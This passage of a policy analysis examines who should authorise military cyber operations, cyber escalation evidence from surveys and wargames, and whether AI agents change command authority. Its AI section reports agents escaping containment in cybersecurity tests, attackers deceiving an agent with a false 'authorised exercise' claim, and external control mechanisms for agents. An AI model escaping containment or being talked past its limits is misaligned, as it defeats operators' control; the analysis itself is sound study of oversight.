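It still depends on someone finding the dangerous connections first. McGraw considers the related objection that a regional commander would miss effects outside his region, and answers that no one can have complete awareness. That is true, but officials in the capital may still see more than a brigade commander does.

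Delegation could also create problems for other commanders. Carvelli expected staffs to manage with ready-made tools, because most countries run commercial software. But Bass and Shives, who want delegation as much as he does, describe strategic cyber tools as made for one target and easy to patch against once exposed. A brigade that uses such a tool to disable one radar may use up access that another commander was saving for a bigger operation.

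### Release kept at the top

Supporters of central control borrow much of their thinking from nuclear weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without a valid order. These requirements conflict. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one who cannot get the code. Political leaders also demand tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones.

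*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) recounts how American presidents from Eisenhower to Ford authorized up to seven senior commanders to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as an attack that left no time to reach the president. This pre-delegation was easy to arrange and legally simple. The president kept formal authority and could take back control once communications returned.

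It also had a flaw that no wording could fix. A commander who is to act when the president is unreachable must hold everything he needs to issue a valid order. His subordinates then cannot tell whether an order is authorised, so the system relies on his integrity.

The scope of pre-delegated authority was also hard to contain. The case for pre-delegation was strongest for defensive weapons, such as nuclear air-defence missiles, which had to be fired quickly to be effective. Yet by 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended separate responses to the two countries and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. Feaver and Geers think authority to use cyber weapons would spread from defence to attack even more easily, because those weapons are less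 destructive.

They see real similarities between nuclear and cyber attacks. Both can come fast and by surprise, and both involve technology that few political leaders understand. But they find two differences that weaken the case for pre-delegation in cyber operations. Unlike a ballistic missile, a cyber attack may not reveal where it came from, so a commander who hits back quickly may hit the wrong country. Presidents also accepted the risks of nuclear pre-delegation because they might otherwise have lost the ability to retaliate at all, whereas delaying a cyber operation rarely does comparable harm.

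Feaver and Geers would therefore give commanders more freedom mainly in defence, where they can block malicious code without knowing who sent it. They leave some room for a counterattack on a foreign computer when there is no time to consult and no other way to stop a grave attack. The marines in Edwards's account wanted more freedom than this.

By this reasoning, the task force has a weak case for holding authority over the breaker, because it is planning its own attack days ahead and the capital has not been destroyed. The president can consider the attack on the substation now. He can also approve an attack on the second substation in case the radar crew changes power lines, but that would be a form of pre-delegation, even if it covers only one night and two breakers. For a planned operation, the two camps therefore disagree less than their language suggests.

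Entanglement gives supporters of central control a more specific argument. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) describes three ways a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its nuclear forces. It could mistake spying for an attack. Code that an opponent planted in a conventional system could accidentally spread to a nuclear one. Or the state could blame the enemy it was already facing for a third country's intrusion.

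Some systems serve both kinds of force, which makes the second mistake more likely. Acton explains that the United States has early-warning and communications systems that support both nuclear and conventional operations. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he had already warned that a victim could misread an attack on early warning, much as Moscow might have in Posen's Cold War example. In the radar case, the site would go offline just as hostile aircraft approached the coast.

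*Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), by Caitlin Talmadge, examines the danger that a conventional war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists it among the most important works on entanglement. Acton cites Talmadge for the point that a state afraid of losing its nuclear forces might use a few weapons rather than all of them. This makes the danger easier to believe, because leaders would not have to be suicidal to take such a step. They might hope to frighten the enemy into stopping.

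Acton concludes that the officials who would have to manage an escalation should approve any operation that might cause one. In the United States, that generally means Senate-confirmed civilians, and the president if the operation directly affects another country's nuclear forces or their command systems. The planners' own staff should not be the only people who assess the risk, because they seldom have training in how a foreign government would interpret an intrusion. Acton also wants planners to offer at least two options, one of which leaves nuclear systems alone.

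That last rule has an awkward result on the coast. Neither the jammer nor the missile would affect the early-warning site, provided the missile hits only the radar. A president who wanted above all to avoid touching nuclear systems could therefore choose the missile, which is the more violent option. Carvelli's hurried commander also chooses the more violent option, though the president would have a better reason.

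Ben Buchanan's argument concerns an earlier moment, before anyone has ordered an attack. He and Fiona Cunningham set it out for a crisis between the United States and China in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). A state has to prepare most serious cyber attacks inside the opponent's network, and to the opponent this preparation looks almost the same as spying. Some signs may help the opponent tell them apart, such as the kind of network or a sudden rise in traffic to the hidden code, but none is conclusive.

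The intruder can't easily offer reassurance either. It would have to admit where it was, and it could still change its purpose the next day. There is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout first entered the network to spy.

If the opponent finds the team in the substation's network during a crisis, its leaders may assume the worst. They may fear losing a military advantage if they wait, or they may be angry. Technicians who know that such intrusions are routine may not be present. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered intruders in military networks. According to Acton, Richard Clarke of the White House recalled that officials had assumed Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers and, in Buchanan and Cunningham's account, a 20-year-old mentor.

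The 1998 case only partly supports the argument. American officials were alarmed and blamed the wrong party, but they did not use force over the intrusion. Buchanan and Cunningham describe two ways that finding an intruder might lead leaders to use force. They also describe two ways leaders might hold back, either because the threat looks like bluster or because they have good reasons to avoid a war. They conclude only that nobody can dismiss the risk.

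Their argument also exposes a gap in central control as its supporters usually describe it. If the intrusion itself can set off the crisis that Buchanan fears, reserving the final order for the president comes too late. The president would also have to control who enters which networks months earlier, even for the spying that intelligence services do routinely.

Another drawback of moving the decision upwards is that the president and his advisers usually know less than a brigade does about the network, though they know more about the opponent's leaders. Feaver and Geers concede that confusion about hacking could harm leaders' decisions in a way that ignorance of aerodynamics does not when they decide on air strikes. They suggest that leaders might do better to write careful guidance before a crisis, which is an argument for some pre-delegation.

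### Effects before rank

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations, because of how they work, rarely lead to escalation. They therefore doubt the premise that makes the choice of commander seem so urgent.

A state that wants to answer a cyber attack with another one needs access to a suitable target, and it cannot respond quickly unless it has already spent months preparing that access. Even then, it cannot be sure that the attack will work, so cyber is a poor choice for a leader who wants to send a clear and forceful message. The effects are usually limited and often temporary, so the victim can absorb them.

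Secrecy also helps, because when an attack is secret and the attacker can plausibly deny it, the victim's leaders do not face a public that demands revenge. The Lonergans think this gives both sides room to avoid escalating. An attack may also reveal a source of intelligence, which gives a government another reason to hold back. In a 2019 article quoted by Bass and Shives, the Lonergans (Erica then publishing as Borghard) wrote that cyber operations have a "use it and lose it" quality.

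The Lonergans make an exception for a narrow set of conditions, chiefly cyber threats to nuclear command and control, and on this they largely agree with Acton. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) stresses how hard it is to get into such systems and control them secretly. That difficulty is somewhat reassuring about deliberate attacks, but less so about accidents, since the task force in the radar case does not intend to enter the early-warning site.

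Their argument is about escalation, but it has a fairly direct consequence for who should hold the authority. If the substation fed only the radar and some street lights, it would matter little whether a general or the president released the attack, because the opponent would probably put up with a short power cut. But it also feeds the early-warning site, so the attack is dangerous whoever approves it. The sensible rule would then sort operations by what they affect and how the opponent is likely to see them. Carvelli also sorts operations by effect, but he asks whether the attacker can undo the damage, which is the wrong test for the early-warning site.

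The first of two good reasons to hesitate is that the claim rests on a limited historical record. Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States and China had not faced each other in a military crisis since they acquired cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) adds that much of the older debate failed to separate attacks on a battlefield from attacks far behind it, and that many assessments came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Governments also kept tight central control in most of those years, so the lack of escalation is weak evidence about what would happen without that control. A Cato Institute analysis agrees that cyber operations had not been escalatory, but warned that the first Trump administration's looser approval rules could change that, because soldiers planning raids would behave differently from spies building long-term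 access.

The other reason is that an integrated force gives up much of the deniability that the Lonergans' argument relies on. If a substation trips two minutes before enemy helicopters cross the coast, there is little doubt that the enemy caused it, though the same failure at a quiet time might be a fault. Feaver and Geers expect that the circumstances of a real war would usually make the attacker's identity clear.

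Sorting by effect also raises the question of rank again, because somebody has to know, before the attack, that the substation feeds the early-warning site. Acton points out that planners usually cannot test a cyber weapon against its real target, and that a simulation is only as good as the intelligence behind it. If only officials in the capital have that intelligence, then in practice they have to make the decision, or at least share what they know.

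### Where the evidence could settle it

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could move people on all sides.

- How long does a chance last compared with the time approval takes? Edwards describes fleeting chances that disappear while a unit waits hours or days for a decision, but he does not measure them. If most useful operations take months to prepare, a few days of review cost little, unless the target changes at the last moment or the link to the capital fails.
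- Which staff can best predict what an intrusion will do? Delegation looks much safer if a brigade can find the link to the early-warning site by itself. If even the capital often misses such links, central approval gives less protection than its supporters assume.
- Do opponents answer cyber operations with more violence, and does the answer change when the operation accompanies a conventional attack? Experiments and records of past incidents bear on this, though few of them involve two great powers at war.
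- Do commanders who receive authority in advance stay within its limits? The Cold War offers a record for nuclear weapons, and other forces have delegated other kinds of weapon.
- Can the victim tell what an intrusion is for, and who ordered it? If the opponent's leaders cannot distinguish a brigade commander's decision from the president's, they may hold the president responsible for both.

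## Two views on whether AI changes the answer

The arguments for delegation, for central control and for sorting operations by effect all assume that a person holds the authority. They concern what officers know, how well they judge and whether they keep to their limits. Analysts disagree about how far these arguments still apply when software drafts the options or carries out the intrusion. Some regard AI as one more tool that the same commanders use. Others argue that an AI agent does a subordinate's work but lacks much of what makes a subordinate safe to trust.

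### AI as another tool

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a detailed version of the tool view in March 2026. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova 2026) examines how enemies might attack NATO's AI systems and whether military AI makes escalation more likely. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded the work. Kunertova first reviewed public documents and interviewed experts. Scholars and policy experts then tested her assumptions in two discussions at a closed Atlantic Council workshop in Washington. Finally, she wrote scenarios of how AI might change war over the next decade.

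The workshop considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones, in numbers meant to overwhelm the defences. Participants had seven options for responding: diplomacy, economic sanctions, a cyberattack, a conventional strike, electronic warfare such as jamming, directed-energy weapons (lasers and high-power microwaves), and a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They ranked these by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. Participants saw sanctions as a slower, medium-term tool. They thought the nuclear pulse was the least likely response and the most escalatory, and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

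Kunertova concludes that the use of AI does not by itself make an attack escalatory, and that the threshold for escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties. Participants regarded enemy troops close by as more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. On this view, the opponent's leaders in the radar case would react to the loss of their early-warning site in the same way whether a sergeant or an AI agent opened the breaker.

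The ranking also conflicts with the view of officers who see a cyber attack as the mild alternative to a missile, since the participants put both in the same group. But it is hard to know how far to rely on it. The report doesn't say how many people took part, and it describes the order as a ranking of escalatory potential in one place and of preference in another. It also describes no parallel discussion of the same attack without AI, so the finding rests on what experts said about AI rather than on a measurement of whether AI changed their response.

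A 2023 wargame described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to a test. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional nuclear-armed state whose rival was threatening its ally. The organisers split the players at random into two groups, giving one an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and telling the other that these were unknown. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which were scripted to become steadily more aggressive. In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves.

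Each group had about fifteen people, so only a very large difference would have shown up. The game also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, while people made all the decisions on their own side. The result is less reassuring once a war has begun, because CSIS expects gaps in intelligence about an enemy's algorithms to make escalation more likely at that stage.

Some supporters of the tool view go further and argue that AI can steady a chain of command. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) reviews their arguments for nuclear decisions. Better analysis could make leaders less likely to misread an opponent, and better detection could prevent some of the technical failures that caused false alarms in the past. Simulations could let leaders practise hard choices before a crisis and see more of the possible motives behind an opponent's moves.

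In the radar case, software could compare every proposed target with the wiring diagrams of the whole coast, even at night, when a brigade staff has neither the people nor the time to do so. It might then find the link between the substation and the early-warning site. That would partly answer the main objection to delegation, that lower commanders can't see such links. The software could also record which sources it had checked and what the commander had seen before he decided, so that investigators would not have to rely on memory.

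Zatsepina doubts that this will happen in practice because the benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. Her objection is strong against schemes that need the opponent's cooperation, such as using AI to verify arms control. It is weaker against checking the wiring diagrams, which one side can do alone, though inaccurate or incomplete diagrams would make that check unreliable.

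The claim that AI gives people more time is shakier. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2023 that AI could make commanders' decisions both faster and better. Participants in a Carnegie Endowment (2024) workshop on an imagined Taiwan crisis also raised reasons to expect the opposite. AI systems sort data but also produce more of it, and decision-makers would have to spend time weighing and authenticating the extra material. Even where AI saves an hour, the staff can use it to recheck the target or to attack an hour earlier. If both sides attack earlier, neither gains time to think. Chernavskikh and Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warn that military AI may compress the time for decisions even when it is not connected to nuclear weapons. They add that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may push a decision-maker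 towards acting.

Kunertova accepts much of this. She thinks AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, even though AI is not escalatory in itself. She proposes that NATO members agree in advance on what would trigger a response, and pre-delegate command authority for situations that leave very little time. Feaver and Geers, worried about hitting the wrong country, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. If AI also makes it harder to tell who attacked, as Kunertova's participants expected, it increases the pressure for a quick pre-delegated response while weakening the case for one.

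### An AI agent in a subordinate's place

The tool view fits best when software advises a commander, and less well when an agent takes a subordinate's place under mission command. The differences between the agent and the subordinate don't all support the same conclusion.

Mission command relies on the subordinate to fill in what the order leaves out. A lieutenant ordered to keep the radar from detecting the helicopters would probably realise, without being told, that his commander also wants to avoid a nuclear crisis. A language model can restate the commander's intent fluently and may know the doctrine better than the lieutenant. It is harder to tell whether an agent running on the model will respect an unwritten limit that interferes with its task.

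Someone can also mislead the agent about the intent, as the attackers did in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed by claiming that their work was an authorised exercise. People fall for such stories too, but a lieutenant who has served under the same commander for a year knows what that commander's orders usually look like and can telephone if one seems odd.

A soldier who opens the breaker without authority may go to prison, while an AI agent has no career or freedom to lose. Its developers can penalise unwanted behaviour during training, but this mainly affects how it behaves in situations that resemble the training, whereas the threat of a court-martial can restrain a soldier even in a situation nobody foresaw. Fear of punishment also leads people to hide mistakes and avoid taking the initiative, and an agent has no career to protect by covering up an error. Still, any deterrent has to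 work on the people who field and supervise the agent. Punishing those people is fair only if they could have prevented the harm, which depends largely on speed.

Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute is mainly about speed. It describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system in effect exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. The agent in the substation's network could reach the district's control centre before the officer watching it has finished reading the first error message. The commander is then responsible for a decision he never made. A fast human subordinate can also get ahead of his superior, but usually by minutes or hours, and each of his actions takes time.

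When something has gone wrong, a superior can ask a human subordinate why he did it. The answer may be self-serving or mistaken, but the superior can question him further and compare his account with what others saw. An AI agent can keep a complete log of its commands, which most people can't do under stress. The log shows what the agent did and in what order, but not necessarily why. A language model can readily produce an explanation, but it may not match the computation that led to the act. The log would probably be more useful than the lieutenant's memory to an inquiry into the substation attack. It would help a commander much less when he has to decide at 02:05 whether to trust the agent's next step.

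The recent evidence on AI agents looks worst on whether they keep to orders. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during tests of cybersecurity tasks. The marines in Edwards's account, by contrast, held back when higher command told them to. These cases don't show whether agents exceed their orders more often than people do, because nobody has counted how often human operators do so in similar work. They do show that the problem affects more than one company's agents. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, describes a "control deficit" in such agents and attributes it partly to technical weaknesses, partly to a lack of trust between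 operators and agents, and partly to weak governance.

Mission command complicates the comparison because it sometimes calls for departing from the plan. Armies tolerate this from officers whose judgment they have tested over years. An AI agent that can never depart from the plan will fail whenever the network differs from what the plan assumed, which happens often. To allow some departures, its designers have to specify which ones, which requires them to foresee much of what mission command leaves to the person on the spot.

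Oktenli proposes to build the commander's authority into the system. A mechanism outside the AI model, ideally including hardware that the model doesn't control, would decide whether each action may go ahead. An enemy who deceived the model would still face this mechanism and could not bypass it by persuasion. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation came. The agent's freedom would also depend on the target, so it could collect sensor data by itself but would need a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

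These proposals address the speed problem directly, but the pause for authorisation makes the most important actions wait for a human. Oktenli says that slowing autonomy to human speed would give the enemy the advantage. If the link to headquarters fails at 02:09, the agent aborts and the radar stays on as the helicopters approach.

Inaction isn't always safe either. Suppose the link fails at 02:20, after the breaker has opened. A system that stops whenever it lacks authorisation would leave the hospital and the early-warning site without power, because nobody has authorised it to close the breaker again. The designers would have to treat restoring power as part of the original approval.

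A more basic difficulty with the rule about targets is that the mechanism needs someone to have labelled the substation correctly. If the substation is listed only as "coastal power supply", with no mention of the early-warning site, the mechanism will let the agent through. Acton's worry about planners who can't predict what an intrusion will do therefore applies to the mechanism as much as to a brigade commander.

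### When experts are no longer scarce

Comparing one AI agent with one officer ignores the effect of deploying many agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that people have long called cyber weapons strategic but have almost always used them tactically. This is because attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, struggled with complicated secrecy rules and, above all, lacked enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease all three constraints, especially the shortage of experts, and so to increase the strategic potential of cyber operations considerably.

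Recent tests give his premise some support. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance showed no statistically significant improvement at offensive cyber tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The legal and policy journal Just Security reports that in tests by the AI security firm Irregular, leading models scored near zero on expert-level attack problems until mid-2025 and solved about 60 percent of them by late that autumn.

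Keeping secret access to an electricity company's network for months differs from solving a set problem. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automated attacks are fast but almost certain to alert the victim, and that agents are less reliable when the attacker wants a specific effect on a specific system. A person can correct the agent or plan a deception, but this slows the attack. If that is right, AI adds most to broad, easily detected attacks and least to operations like the twenty-minute power cut.

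Even so, a larger supply of capable operators would weaken two arguments from the debate over human commanders. If agents could do much of the work that only a few trained teams can do now, commanders could fairly argue that the shortage of teams no longer justifies central control. The Lonergans' case that cyber operations rarely escalate also depends partly on the time needed to prepare access for a response. A state with thousands of agents might have access ready in many more places, and could respond to a cyber attack sooner and more widely.

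Predicting effects would not become easier at the same rate. An armed force could launch many more operations with only slightly better knowledge of what each would do, and with no more senior officials to review them. This would make central control more useful but also harder to carry out.

### Ten posts and one model

Human subordinates have one more advantage that is easy to overlook, which is that they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the opponent has ten observation posts along the coast. On any night each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, and three alarms on the same night trigger a military response. If the posts err independently, the chance of a false response is one minus the chances of exactly zero, one and two alarms:

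1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ − 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.0009

That is about one false response in three years. Now suppose all ten posts use the same AI model, so that anything that causes a false alarm at one post causes one at all of them. Each post is still right 98 percent of the time, but the chance of a false response on any night is now 0.02, some 23 times higher. The opponent would respond to a false alarm about once every fifty nights.

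The shared model does have the advantage of producing fewer nights with any false alarm. With independent posts, at least one raises a false alarm on about 18 percent of nights, compared with 2 percent under the shared model. A commander who saw only how many nights were quiet might well think the new system better. But the rule of three alarms was supposed to protect him from isolated errors, and the shared model's errors occur at several posts at once.

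Real systems would fall somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to keep each post's total chance of a false alarm at 2 percent but assume that part of it comes from a failure that affects all ten posts at once.

| Part of each post's false alarms that comes from a common failure | Chance of a false response on one night | Compared with independent posts | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
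| None | 0.0009 | 1 | 3 years |
| 10% | 0.0026 | 3 times | 1 year |
| 25% | 0.0054 | 6 times | 6 months |
| 50% | 0.0101 | 12 times | 3 months |
| All | 0.0200 | 23 times | 50 nights |

When only a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause, the risk triples. That small common part then accounts for most of the risk, and adding more posts would not reduce it.

Adding a second model doesn't automatically help either. If five posts use one model and five use another, and each model fails at all its posts together, then either failure is enough to produce three alarms. The chance of a false response rises to almost 0.04, about twice as high as with a single model. The second model helps only if the commander changes the rule to require alarms from posts of both kinds. If the two models fail independently, the chance of a false response then falls to 0.0004, but he may not respond to a real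 attack that only one model detects.

However, models from different companies don't seem to fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An armed force that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

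*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. If the false alarms of the two models on the coast were as closely correlated, the chance of both failing on the same night would be about 0.015 instead of 0.0004. This figure is only an illustration, because forecasting questions differ from radar signals. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which would make them look more alike.

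*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more general objection. How far models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and hard questions trip up everyone. Human crews would not be fully independent either, since they attend the same schools and use the same type of radar, and a strange echo might fool several of them. The figure of 23 therefore comes from comparing the worst case for AI with the best case for people, and the real difference is probably smaller. There is some evidence that a difference remains. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks language models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

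Armed forces could address this when they buy models by testing candidates together and choosing a second model partly because it makes different mistakes from the first, even if another candidate scored slightly higher. Earlier research reviewed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

The same problem can arise inside a single headquarters. If the lawyer, the intelligence officer and the targeting staff all check a proposal against one model's summary, their three approvals are little more informative than one. A second model might not catch an omission in the summary. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

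## Do cyber operations make a military conflict more violent?

Researchers have mostly studied cyber operations that replace conventional attacks, but an integrated force will more often use the two together. If the task force opens the breaker instead of firing the missile, the question is whether the opponent reacts less violently to a power cut than to an explosion. But if it opens the breaker and also fires missiles elsewhere along the coast that night, the opponent will react to the missiles anyway, and the question is whether the power cut adds anything to that reaction.

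Healey and Jervis (2020) describe four ways in which cyber conflict can calm or inflame a crisis. Which of them operates depends on how close the two states already are to war. In relative peace, a cyber operation can work as a "pressure release" because it lets a government act without using force. Near a war the effect can reverse, which they call the "escalation inversion". Optimists and pessimists could therefore both be right at different points in the same crisis.

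### Surveys of the public

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people judge an attack only by the harm it does. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and had each read about a cyber attack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack on the country's critical infrastructure, with varying severity. They found that the type of attack also mattered. When thousands of Americans had been killed, 42 percent of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes after a cyber attack, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one, according to the researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science site.

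Support was therefore 13 points lower after a cyber attack than after a conventional one. That is a sizeable gap, but 42 percent of respondents were still prepared to bomb another country over a cyber attack. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, reports from the published version of the study that many respondents would not support even digital retaliation for a cyber attack as damaging as an airstrike. Kreps and Schneider see a drawback in this restraint, because an opponent has less reason to fear a threat of retaliation that the public would not support.

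The explanations offered for this discount are guesses. Respondents may have been unable to imagine a cyber attack that kills thousands, because none had happened. That reason would disappear after one deadly attack. They may also have doubted that anyone could identify the attacker, or found an attack without bombs less frightening. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study, notes that cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects, which makes the discount harder to explain, and examines secrecy as a possible cause. If secrecy is the cause, the discount may not apply in the radar case, where helicopters cross the coast minutes after the lights go out.

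Deaths seem to reduce the discount. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in several countries television news reports of cyber or conventional terror attacks. They found that only the cyber attacks that killed people increased support for military retaliation. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Leal and Musgrave also found that people wanted harsher retaliation as the harm rose, though not linearly. Their respondents thought billions of dollars of economic damage deserved about the same response as several deaths.

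For the task force, this makes the hospital on the substation's supply line an escalation risk as well as a legal problem. The public does not react strongly to attacks like a twenty-minute power cut that harms nobody, but it may if the power cut kills two patients.

These surveys are limited because the public doesn't decide how to respond to an attack. Leaders may take account of public anger, especially in a democracy, but they also have intelligence, advisers and military options that the respondents lacked. A more important limitation here is that neither research team asked how people would react to a cyber attack and a conventional attack at once. Kreps and Schneider compared a cyber attack with an airstrike, and Shandler and colleagues compared cyber terrorism with conventional terrorism.

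### A crisis simulation with three thousand people

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) reports a survey of about a thousand adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel. The polling company YouGov ran it between December 2018 and January 2019. Respondents read about a crisis between Green and Purple, two invented nuclear powers that were rivals with a territorial dispute. In the role of an adviser, they then recommended that Green de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate.

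The researchers divided the respondents at random into four groups. The crisis began with a cyber incident for two of the groups and without one for the other two. Within each pair, one group could choose cyber operations as part of its response and the other could not. Jensen and Valeriano published the results country by country. Added together, their counts for 2,993 respondents come out like this:

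| Version of the crisis | De-escalate | Proportional response | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident, cyber responses available | 337 (45.2%) | 327 (43.8%) | 82 (11.0%) |
| Cyber incident, no cyber responses | 344 (45.9%) | 330 (44.1%) | 75 (10.0%) |
| No cyber incident, cyber responses available | 351 (46.9%) | 324 (43.3%) | 74 (9.9%) |
| No cyber incident, no cyber responses | 336 (44.9%) | 333 (44.5%) | 80 (10.7%) |

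Of the people who had cyber responses available, 10.4 percent chose to escalate, compared with 10.3 percent of those who did not have them. The margin of error on that difference is about two percentage points, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely among people like these. This is decent evidence that cyber operations don't escalate a crisis merely by being part of it.

Jensen and Valeriano go further and conclude that cyber operations offer an "offramp", a way out of a crisis that would otherwise get worse. But overall, people with cyber options did not de-escalate more often or escalate less often than people without them, and an offramp should have produced at least one of those effects. The researchers point to the Russians, who de-escalated somewhat more often when they had cyber options (53 percent against 49), but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in samples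 of 500. The Israelis de-escalated less often with cyber options (45 percent) than without them (49 percent). The strong statistical significance they report comes from differences between the three countries, not between the four versions of the crisis.

The better argument for an offramp comes from the people who chose a proportional response. Of those who had no cyber options, 37 percent included a show of military force, compared with 24 percent of those who had some. This suggests that people used cyber operations in place of military threats, but some of the drop is probably due to the second group's longer list of options. The share who chose economic sanctions against individuals also fell from 37 to 24 percent.

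In an analysis of this research, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, similarly calls the claims about de-escalation "extrapolations rather than direct findings", because the studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. Jensen and Valeriano have since worked with Sam Whitt to try to supply more direct evidence. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) bases the argument for de-escalation on an experimental wargame.

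In the 2019 survey, however, among the small number of people who escalated and had cyber options, 24 Russians and 8 Americans chose to attack the rival's nuclear command and control. These numbers are too small to prove much about either country, but they show that some people will choose the most dangerous cyber operation when it is on a list of options, which is roughly how a staff would present it to a commander.

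### Wargames with experts

In a wargame, the players have to argue about what to do. Schneider, who has run such games for more than a decade, described her method to The Record (*Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most*). She seats players in groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or minister of war. Each group writes down what it will do and why, and afterwards the players answer questions individually.

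Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, ran a crisis game repeatedly over two years with more than 500 players. Cyber operations took up more and more of the players' attention but had little influence on the overall violence of the crises. Before a war, players used them mainly alongside diplomacy, to shape what people believed about the crisis. After a war had escalated, they used them to support military operations. (In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, published in 2023, the same researchers used a game with 580 players to study nuclear stability.)

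This sequence fits an integrated force. Cyber operations accompanied the fighting once it had started, and the players did not go to war over them. In CFR's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons in a Crisis*, Schneider had earlier described much the same finding from Naval War College games held from 2011 to 2016 with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. According to Jensen and Valeriano's summary, those players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes, and worried that doing so would raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

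If players held back their most dangerous cyber operations because they feared escalation, the lack of escalation in the games partly reflects their caution. A brigade with its own authority and a helicopter flight to protect might be less cautious. The games also can't show what would happen if commanders used cyber operations more readily than the players did, as most armies would like.

Schneider's explanation, which she calls a hunch, is that the players stayed calm because a cyber attack makes people stop and think. Nothing explodes, so someone has to work out whether the system failed by itself or somebody broke it, and by then the first anger has passed. This seems plausible for a company that finds its files deleted on a quiet morning, but the crew of the coastal radar, with aircraft already on the way, would probably skip most of that investigation.

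A different game, Tantalus, tested how players use threats. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 games with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, received any threats from the others, and could then change the action before carrying it out, which showed when a threat worked. Threatened players gave up planned cyber attacks about as often as planned conventional ones. But players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyber attack themselves, apparently because they saw cyber attacks as inevitable.

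Tantalus supports the finding that people tolerate cyber operations more readily than physical attacks. It also suggests that this tolerance is a habit rather than a necessity, since threats worked when players did make them. Habits can change after a bad experience. For *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson put American policymakers through a fictional deadly cyber attack and concluded that the players had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Policymakers' past restraint may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a real attack of that kind.

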